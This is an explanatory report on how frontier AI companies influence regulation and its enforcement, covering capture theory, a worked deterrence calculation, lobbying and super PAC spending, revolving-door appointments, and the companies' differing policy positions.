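# Industry influence on enforcement and oversight of frontier AI developers

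## When does industry influence on regulation become capture?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now the AI division of SpaceX). Governments supervise them through statutes, voluntary agreements and national AI strategies. The strategies set priorities and assign tasks to agencies but usually lack the force of law. The companies help write all three by answering official calls for comment, briefing legislators and proposing wording, some of which ends up in the final text.

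Critics often call the outcome of industry influence regulatory capture, meaning roughly that regulation (or its absence) serves an industry against the public interest because of the industry's own efforts. The charge contains three claims: that a policy matches what companies wanted, that the companies caused it, and that it harms the public. People often treat evidence for the first, which is easy to find, as evidence for the other two. But a government may have its own reasons for adopting a policy that companies wanted, and a policy that companies did bring about may still benefit the public.

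Oversight means looking into what a developer does, through reports, tests, audits or inspections. Enforcement means using legal power to investigate a breach, order a change or impose a penalty. Accountability is a developer's duty to answer for its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. It is the vaguest of these terms. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) quotes a description of public accountability as a "hurrah-word", something nobody can be against. A government laboratory that tests a model by agreement with its developer is doing oversight. If the laboratory has no power to act on what it finds, it is not doing enforcement, and the developer is accountable only if someone else has that power.

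### Why governments consult the companies they supervise

Officials writing rules for frontier models need to know how companies train them, what the models can do and how they fail. The companies hold most of that knowledge. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on legal disputes over AI, lists seven advantages that developers and deployers hold over anyone who requests information from them. Access to the model comes first, because it allows direct testing on new inputs. The list also includes data, expertise, computing power and software tools, which matter even to those who have access. An agency that obtained a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would still need expensive chips and scarce specialists to learn much from them.

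*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates "upstream" information, about how a developer built and tested a model, from "downstream" information, about its deployment and use. Developers have a record of withholding or limiting access to upstream information, some of which only they can supply, such as where the training data came from.

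Governments are also short of people who could interpret the answers. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which the office linked to uncompetitive pay. Hiring would fix only part of this. Even expert officials lack working knowledge of how users behave or how a firm weighs tradeoffs, because people gain this knowledge inside the firm. Officials therefore ask the firms, which have a stake in how they answer.

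Other regulators cope with well-informed industries largely because they can compel disclosure. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI is different because governments have not settled whether or how to regulate it, so they have no agreed basis for saying what they are entitled to see. The power to demand a company's tax records or inspect its factory rests on an earlier decision about what companies must do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Meanwhile, regulators get much of their information from what companies choose to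 tell them, and *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that AI firms may be able to manipulate that information, much as financial firms game stress tests.

Consulting developers is still proper, and a government that refused to do so would probably write worse rules. Even *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the danger of capture, calls industry participation an important part of the policy process.

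### What the theorists meant

The classic account is by the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that the state has a power no company has, the power to coerce, and that an industry can use it to get cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. A subsidy draws in new firms that then share it, a problem the industry can avoid by keeping rivals out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

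Stigler's most vivid example is truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler then compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less), and where the roads were better. He argues that voters put up with such rules because political decisions bind everyone at once and voting separately on each issue would be far too burdensome.

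Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in the online publication ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, citing the "acquired by the industry" line as the main example.

Later economists looked more closely at what happens inside the agency. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed this work using a three-tier model in which a legislature relies on an agency to supervise a firm, and each party has different information. The firm would often prefer that the agency not learn something, or not pass it on. The review covers routes to influence such as revolving doors between agency and industry, lobbying through the supply of information, and coercive pressure. It also gives two definitions of capture,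 both of which Dickinson quotes. The broad one is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form, while the narrow one covers only regulated monopolies that manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition is too loose to settle arguments about AI policy, since any comment letter that changed an official's mind would count as capture.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) describes a form of capture that needs no corrupt or even sympathetic official. She looked mainly at US pollution rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything participants submit, without limiting the volume or charging them for the agency's reading time, so well-funded participants have every reason to send more. As the record grows longer and more technical, public-interest groups run out of money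 and expertise and drop out. The agency is left with a mass of material from one side, which can back it with a credible threat to sue. Wagner calls this information capture and argues that it can happen even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anything.

Wagner's term refers to an excess of information, whereas the usual worry with frontier AI is that regulators have too little. But she also counts secrecy among the obstacles that shut other participants out, so "information capture" can reasonably cover influence that a company gains because the regulator depends on it for facts. Flooding regulators with information may be the lesser problem in AI policy, since *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

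Stigler described firms acquiring regulation to keep rivals out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that firms can also capture a policy process to reduce regulation or weaken its enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Their examples include federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared state mortgage laws inapplicable to the banks they supervised. Overriding state law with national law in this way is called preemption. Later in the volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

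They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. On this point they disagree with Dickinson, who sees the risk of capture as one reason to pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies and to rely on general ones, such as those on fraud and negligence. If corrosive capture is real, a decision not to regulate may itself be the result of industry influence. The disagreement is over whether a compromised rule is better than no rule, which has to be judged case by case.

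### What it takes to prove capture

For Carpenter and Moss, capture means that regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply three things:

1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning a stated view of what would serve the public, definite enough that evidence or argument could defeat it.
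2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Identifying capture starts with defining the public interest, a step people skip because it is so hard. One workable measure, which Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, is the set of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency that excuses an industry from duties in such a statute has moved away from a public interest set out in law. The measure is less useful when the statute is in dispute or when no statute exists.

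Agreement between a policy and a company's wishes does not pass this test, because it does not show that the public lost anything or who caused what. If a developer asks a government to spend more on model testing and the government does, the developer may have persuaded it, or officials may have already planned the spending. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the book, lists several patterns that can produce the same correlation, among them ordinary representation and a coincidence of public and industry interests. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll's warning about tautology. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

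An industry's motive to influence its regulator does not prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss observe that this letter, which scholars have long quoted as proof of early capture, proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

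California's 2018 consumer privacy law is a more recent case in which good evidence of industry influence falls short of showing capture. The legislature hurried the law through to head off a ballot initiative. According to Dickinson, lawmakers relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, and industry groups worked to weaken the bill's most aggressive provisions instead of trying to kill it. That is decent evidence for the third step, and for some movement away from what voters seemed ready to approve. But Dickinson doesn't claim that the ballot initiative would have been good policy, and grants that the law expanded users' rights. Without the first step, we can say only that industry influenced the law. If this was capture at all, it looks like the weak kind.

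Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard may miss real cases, since companies seldom document an intent to harm the public. They think Stigler's airline regulator comes closest to meeting it in the United States, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They apply the same test to cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. Wagner's information capture can fail the test because it doesn't require intent. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by an agency acting on its own is more likely to qualify than deregulation through elected politicians, in which voters have had some say. An industry can therefore have a great deal of influence, some of it harmful, even when capture can't be proved.

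### Where influence can act on enforcement

A law affects a developer's behaviour only if several steps happen in sequence. A statute must give an agency a mandate. Developers must report information to the agency, and its staff must have the expertise to understand it. The agency must then decide to investigate, impose a penalty, and defend that penalty in court. Industry can influence any of these steps.

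A law's mandate depends on its definitions and exemptions, so a company can weaken a bill without opposing it. Kwon and Casper, reviewing frontier AI rules as of January 2026, found that California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, covers models that companies use only internally but doesn't define key words that trigger its requirements, such as "extensively". The law requires confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and it doesn't provide for independent verification. Lobbying, haste or the difficulty of the subject can all produce gaps like these, and nobody can tell which did from the text alone.

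Companies can influence an agency's staffing through its budget and by competing for the same specialists. An agency short of experts may also adopt the industry's view of what counts as a problem. The decision to investigate is harder for outsiders to observe, because an agency that never opens a case may leave little public record of having considered one. Here Carpenter and Moss distinguish the implicit bribe from the threat, in which a regulator may want to act but hold back for fear of political or legal retaliation. If a case goes ahead, the company can bargain over the size of the penalty or settle by promising to change.

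Court review can both increase industry's influence over regulators and limit it. In the rulemakings that Wagner studied, threats to sue came mostly from industry, which gives officials a reason to soften a rule before it reaches a judge. But US courts also widened the rules on who may sue, so that public-interest groups could challenge agencies that stray from what Congress promised.

Some invented numbers show why the middle of the chain matters so much. Suppose a law requires a safety test before each major release, with a maximum fine of $50 million for skipping it. Skipping it saves the developer $4 million. The agency has a 5 percent chance of detecting the breach, and for simplicity it always imposes the maximum fine on breaches it detects. Then:

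expected penalty = probability of detection × fine = 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the test, gaining $1.5 million on average even though the fine is more than twelve times what it saved. The fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 8 percent ($4 million divided by $50 million). The table changes one variable at a time.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected penalty | Average gain from skipping the test |
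|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law as passed | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Legislature doubles the fine | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | loss of $1 million |
| Agency doubles its detection rate | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | loss of $1 million |
| Budget cut halves the detection rate | 2.5% | $50 million | $1.25 million | $2.75 million |
| Agency settles for a fifth of the maximum | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |

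The calculation leaves out bad publicity, private lawsuits and orders to withdraw a product, which would all add to the deterrent. It also assumes that a company weighs a small chance of a large loss at its expected value, but a cautious company would give it more weight.

A low chance of detection is a plausible assumption for frontier AI, especially for models that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper note that a public release generates user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal use does not. Giving outside testers access helps, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), bugs frequently evade testers, particularly those with limited access or resources, so a clean result does not mean that the risk is low. A company that wanted a weaker law could therefore leave the maximum fine alone and press for narrower reporting duties or a smaller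 agency budget. These changes attract less attention and can reduce the expected penalty just as much.

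## By what channels do AI companies influence policy, and what do they spend?

A company that wants narrower reporting duties or a smaller budget for its regulator can lobby legislators, answer public calls for comment, pay for election advertising or hire former officials. It may also gain influence when its own people take government posts, and it can shape what officials read and which problems they think need solving. Only part of this leaves a public record. US companies, for instance, must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying but not what they say in private meetings. Evidence about which channels matter most therefore comes largely from interviews and press reports.

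### Two attempts to map the channels

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

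Agenda-setting (steering officials toward certain problems and remedies) came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence over what researchers study and conclude) in 10, and information management (choosing which facts to release) in 9. The media came up in seven interviews, as did the high status of technology executives. Only one expert brought up flooding officials with material, the tactic Wagner described.

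These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, which may differ from how much it affected policy. The table may also have prompted some answers, and readers can't check anecdotes from anonymous sources. Most experts did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, which was Stigler's concern. The experts said little about enforcement, probably because no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

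*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on news coverage instead. It groups 27 mechanisms into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee), market influence, elusion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two team members read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Of these, 25 came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters stories from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team found 249 instances in total, and only 11 articles with none.

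The total depends heavily on judgment. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion. The choice of articles also affected the total. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Companies lobby constantly, so the low figure probably reflects what Reuters considers news.

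Birhane and colleagues say that their study doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs and can't link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Some of their categories would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. One mechanism is "government adopting industry framing", which counts agreement between officials and companies as a sign of capture. Another is disregard for existing law, such as copyright or privacy law, but a company that breaks a law may be exploiting weak enforcement without having done anything to weaken it. The taxonomy is a useful checklist of places to look for capture, but the number 249 is weak evidence of how successful the industry has been.

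### Shaping what officials know and worry about

Companies can shape the policy agenda well before anyone drafts a bill. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies warning that regulation would give China the lead in AI, running workshops for officials on which harms matter, and publishing safety policies that then became a starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where anyone who disagrees has to argue against them using their own statistics.

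*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how claims about safety can serve this purpose. In a 2023 response to a US request for comment, OpenAI called the evaluation of AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help it mature. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was discussing SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the largest developers. Yet both companies' voluntary safety frameworks use evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In these frameworks, Anthropic describes the evaluations as "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI calls them "science-backed".

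Yew and Judge argue that these two descriptions support each other. If the tests are rigorous, officials can rely on companies' own commitments. If the science is young, binding law should wait while governments and companies pay for more research, and that research makes the tests look more rigorous. Together, the descriptions steer oversight toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge also note that companies have cited open model releases when asking for exemptions, and that using one AI system to supervise another can make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

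But the two descriptions can both be true. A test can be good enough for a company to use in deciding whether to add safeguards and still be too crude to write into a statute that may stand for years. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail to protect anyone. Their evidence, mostly public statements by companies, shows what the companies argued but not whether the argument changed officials' minds.

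The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares two federal testing agreements with the tech industry's response to SB 1047. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, on research and testing of their models. The AI Now Institute took this as a sign that the government had accepted regulation led by industry expertise. Meanwhile, large parts of the tech industry fought SB 1047, although the bill would have required only baseline documentation and review, and only from the largest companies. The comparison suggests that many companies preferred testing they could agree to over duties a state could enforce. It doesn't show that the federal agreements caused the opposition to the bill, or that companies signed them to stop the bill.

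Information management is easier to document. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published much less about how it had built the model than it had for earlier ones. One expert told Wei and colleagues that other developers were also disclosing more at the time. OpenAI's reasons included competition and safety, so it may not have been trying to keep information from regulators. Still, officials knew less about the most capable model of the day than about its predecessors. Companies can also release favourable facts selectively. Another expert described them sharing examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that regulators had less need to intervene.

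The industry influences universities mainly through money and computing power. The AI Safety Fund, which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for, has given grants to independent researchers who study how to evaluate safety risks. Some of that research might not exist without the fund, but the companies that pay for it have an interest in which questions researchers ask. Academics who study large models also often need a company's hardware. Companies can have influence without changing any researcher's opinion because, as the former congressional staffer pointed out, they can find people who already agree with them and support their careers. This influence also reaches researchers who study the harms of technology. According to Birhane and colleagues, big technology companies are major sponsors of the two conferences that published their study and that of Wei and colleagues.

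Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67 percent of quotes came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. The newspaper called the company sources "experts" and their critics "sceptics". Reporters quote companies partly because companies make the products and respond to questions, so the imbalance may have little to do with any campaign. It still affects whom legislators regard as an authority. One expert said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside specialists as out of date and present "the builders" as the only people who understand AI.

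### What companies spend on lobbyists

Lobbying is the channel with the best data. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Companies pay lobbyists partly for access. One expert said elected officials "kind of have to meet with" them because refusing looks like a snub. Companies also act through trade associations, which a congressional staffer said generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. An association's position can look like an industry consensus even when its largest members have the most say in it.

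OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, about 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

*Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian outlet 24 Orë, gives a lower total for the same three companies, almost $6 million for the quarter, a record for each. POGO may have double-counted fees to outside lobbying firms, which those firms report separately but a company's own total should already include. The growth looks similar either way, since the companies' own totals for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about $3.8 million.

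Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is about as much as the three AI companies spent together, on the lower count. The table gives earlier quarters for a wider group, in millions of dollars.

| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
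|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | nearly 6 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | about 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | just over 1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The figures for 2025 come mainly from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and most of those for early 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Most of the April–June figures come from Issue One, a political reform group whose count left out Amazon. Google's April–June figure is its half-year total of about $6.5 million minus its first-quarter spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (2026) took the half-year total from the *Financial Times*. Issue One reports a higher figure for that quarter, $5.3 million, for Google's parent company,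 Alphabet.

The newer companies account for much of the growth. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. But the older companies started from a much higher level. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta's 2025 spending was about 70 percent of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent from the start of 2024 to September 2026.

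None of these totals measures AI lobbying alone. Meta, Google and Amazon also lobby on privacy, children's online safety, taxes, trade and copyright, and US filings list the subjects but not the amount spent on each. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) tried to count only the AI work and found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from it in 2025. The federal filings also omit lobbying in Brussels and in state capitals, where much AI legislation starts.

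The number of lobbyists gives a better sense of what the money buys. Six of the companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight. Issue One found that Alphabet alone paid for 111 in the following quarter. A company with that many can follow a bill through every committee and defend the definitions and exemptions it wants, while a small advocacy group may have to choose one or two bills to work on. That is a large advantage when Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, by one count that POGO cites. But spending can also rise because a company is losing. POGO links the 2026 increase to public criticism of AI and the prospect of more regulation, and a company that faces more bills will hire more lobbyists whether or not the lobbying succeeds.

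### Super PACs and the Bores race

Election spending now far exceeds lobbying spending. By April 2026, according to Tech Oversight, the technology industry had put more than $190 million into super PACs for that year's congressional elections. That is more than three times what Meta, Amazon and Alphabet together spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, but they may give to super PACs, which buy advertisements for or against those candidates.

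Leading the Future, the best-known AI super PAC, favours light national rules over a range of state laws. Its founding backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An opposing group, Public First Action, supports AI safeguards. Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations, according to the *New York Post* story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

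The two camps spent against each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. Groups affiliated with Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort for Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to another PAC backing his campaign. Leading the Future, which had made Bores an early target, and other groups tied to rival AI firms paid for attacks on him. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

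Bores lost despite the $10 million spent to support him, but that doesn't show that the attacks caused his loss, because voters had many other reasons to prefer one candidate or the other. We also can't tell from the result how Lasher will vote on AI. Much of Anthropic's money was unrelated to this race. Its second $20 million arrived in late July, after the primary, and Earle reports that Public First Action had spent little of its money by September. That spending included about $100,000 for an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who had called government oversight of AI "essential".

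The race shows that some AI industry money supports regulation. Anthropic's $40 million is on that side, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. This refutes the common complaint that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO. Critics of Anthropic, including members of Congress whom Earle cites, suspect that it wants rules that would hold back its competitors. If they are right, its money is still industry influence, but in favour of stricter rules.

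A super PAC may have most of its effect on politicians it never spends against. A legislator who has watched a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign over a bill may decide not to sponsor a similar one. In 2023, before any large AI super PAC existed, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such deterrence is nearly impossible to measure because no one records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

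Some money goes to causes that matter to officials personally. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money to rebuild the White House ballroom, a priority of President Trump's, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the president's political action committee. Neither fact shows what the donors received in return, if anything. They may simply want to stay on good terms with a president who has broad discretion over their business, but even that is worrying if his appointees decide whether to investigate them.

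### Moving between companies and government

People who go through the revolving door between government and industry carry knowledge, friendships and expectations with them. Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases of such moves in their sample of 100 articles, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, officials kept a stake in a company while in office.

In an early US case, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a public policy executive at Microsoft. When Schumer later held the first of his private forums on AI in 2023, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives. The hire may have helped, but a company of Microsoft's size and closeness to OpenAI might have had two seats anyway. The French case of Cédric O is clearer. O, a former minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded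 the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

The main US case runs in the opposite direction, from industry into government. In 2025, the venture capitalist David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He was a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. A US criminal statute bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, but the official who appointed them can waive the ban by finding in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, on the grounds that he had sold or was selling many of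 his holdings and that the rest were a small part of his wealth.

The waivers made Sacks's position lawful, but not necessarily wise. The White House both chose Sacks for the job and decided whether his investments disqualified him. But Sacks strongly favoured light regulation, and an adviser with the same views and no investments might have given the same advice. A conflict of interest is a good reason to look for a decision that would meet the test for capture, but it is not evidence that such a decision was made.

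Defenders of these appointments say that governments need people who have built or financed the technology, such as the investor Matt Clifford, who advised the British government. This is a strong argument, because a government that excluded everyone with links to the industry would have few people left who could tell whether a company's safety claims were true. An executive at a US advocacy group compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible specialists either had links to the industry or wanted to work in it later.

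The expertise can still push policy in one direction. The former congressional staffer said that more technical knowledge in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This may be because technical staff catch mistakes in badly designed bills or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them, and an outsider could hardly tell which. The staffer also recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave Congress real help but also made points that suited their employer. Companies also pay for some technical posts in government that would otherwise go unfilled.

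The prospect of a later job in industry matters as much as a past one. An expert at a US think tank predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be in high demand in industry, because how an agency interprets a single line of law could determine a company's fortunes. Officials who expect such an offer have a reason not to antagonize companies, even if nobody mentions a job.

Officials' inexperience can also weaken enforcement, though. A grantmaker at a foundation told Wei and colleagues how Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, even though fair-housing rules already existed. By this account, companies broke such rules, sometimes for ten years, because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening online and lacked the capacity to apply the rules there. Each year without enforcement made the practice seem more normal, and companies built their systems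 around it.

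## Do AI companies want weak rules, or rules that suit them?

AI companies lobby for different things, and some have asked for rules that would bind them. Critics offer two explanations, which are hard to reconcile but each fit some of the companies. One is that the companies want as little regulation as possible. The other is that the largest companies want strict rules because these keep smaller rivals out, as Stigler would have predicted.

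### What the companies ask for

Most of the large developers want federal law to replace state laws on frontier models, but they disagree about what Congress should offer in return. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, along with relief from state AI bills. Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to regulate how companies develop models and states to police harmful uses. Anthropic says it wants more in return. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote in October 2026 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

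OpenAI has changed its position on licensing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the US lead in AI. Anthropic has moved the other way, toward giving governments more power. It endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law, in 2025. In June 2026 it published a framework that would let governments block dangerous AI deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

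The companies disagree less about liability. Google argued in 2025 that developers shouldn't be held responsible when customers misuse a model, because developers often can't see or control how customers use it. Andreessen Horowitz also wants the law to target the people who misuse AI. Anthropic accepted more responsibility for developers in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The letter, as quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked California to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of telling them how to prevent one.

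The sharpest split is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that open models help the United States compete with China. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed about both China and open models throughout 2026. Their positions fit their businesses. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies in more countries build and run models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free one is nearly as good. When Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting knowledge from Claude to build rival systems, some AI researchers suspected that it really wanted a ban on Chinese open-weight models, though the accusation could be accurate even if it also served Anthropic's interests.

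Companies' public positions and lobbying don't always match. Altman told his staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might slow its development of AI, while OpenAI's president was a founding backer of a super PAC that favours light national rules. A company and its president can hold different views, but voters and legislators will struggle to separate them. Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is also mixed. In 2025 it complained that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear to comply with, but a year later groups affiliated with the company spent millions supporting the bill's sponsor.

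### Do strict rules favour the largest companies?

The argument that AI companies want rules that suit them rests on the cost of compliance, most of which is fixed. A company that must write a safety framework, pay outside testers and employ people to report incidents pays roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company spreads that cost over far more revenue.

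The table shows how a compliance cost of $10 million a year would affect three invented companies if the law exempted those with revenue below $500 million.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

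Without the exemption, the law would probably close the start-up, while the leader would barely notice the cost and might gain if the start-up's customers moved to it. With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing, but a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on $10 million in new costs. That gives the company a reason to stay below the threshold, though not a strong one if it expects to grow much further.

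Real laws use thresholds like this. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it praised the exemptions for start-ups and noted that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already follow. The leaders had therefore already done much of the work of complying, and the law would mainly affect any large rival that had not. This gives the leaders an advantage, but a legislature would also write such a law if it thought their practices were good and wanted everyone to adopt them.

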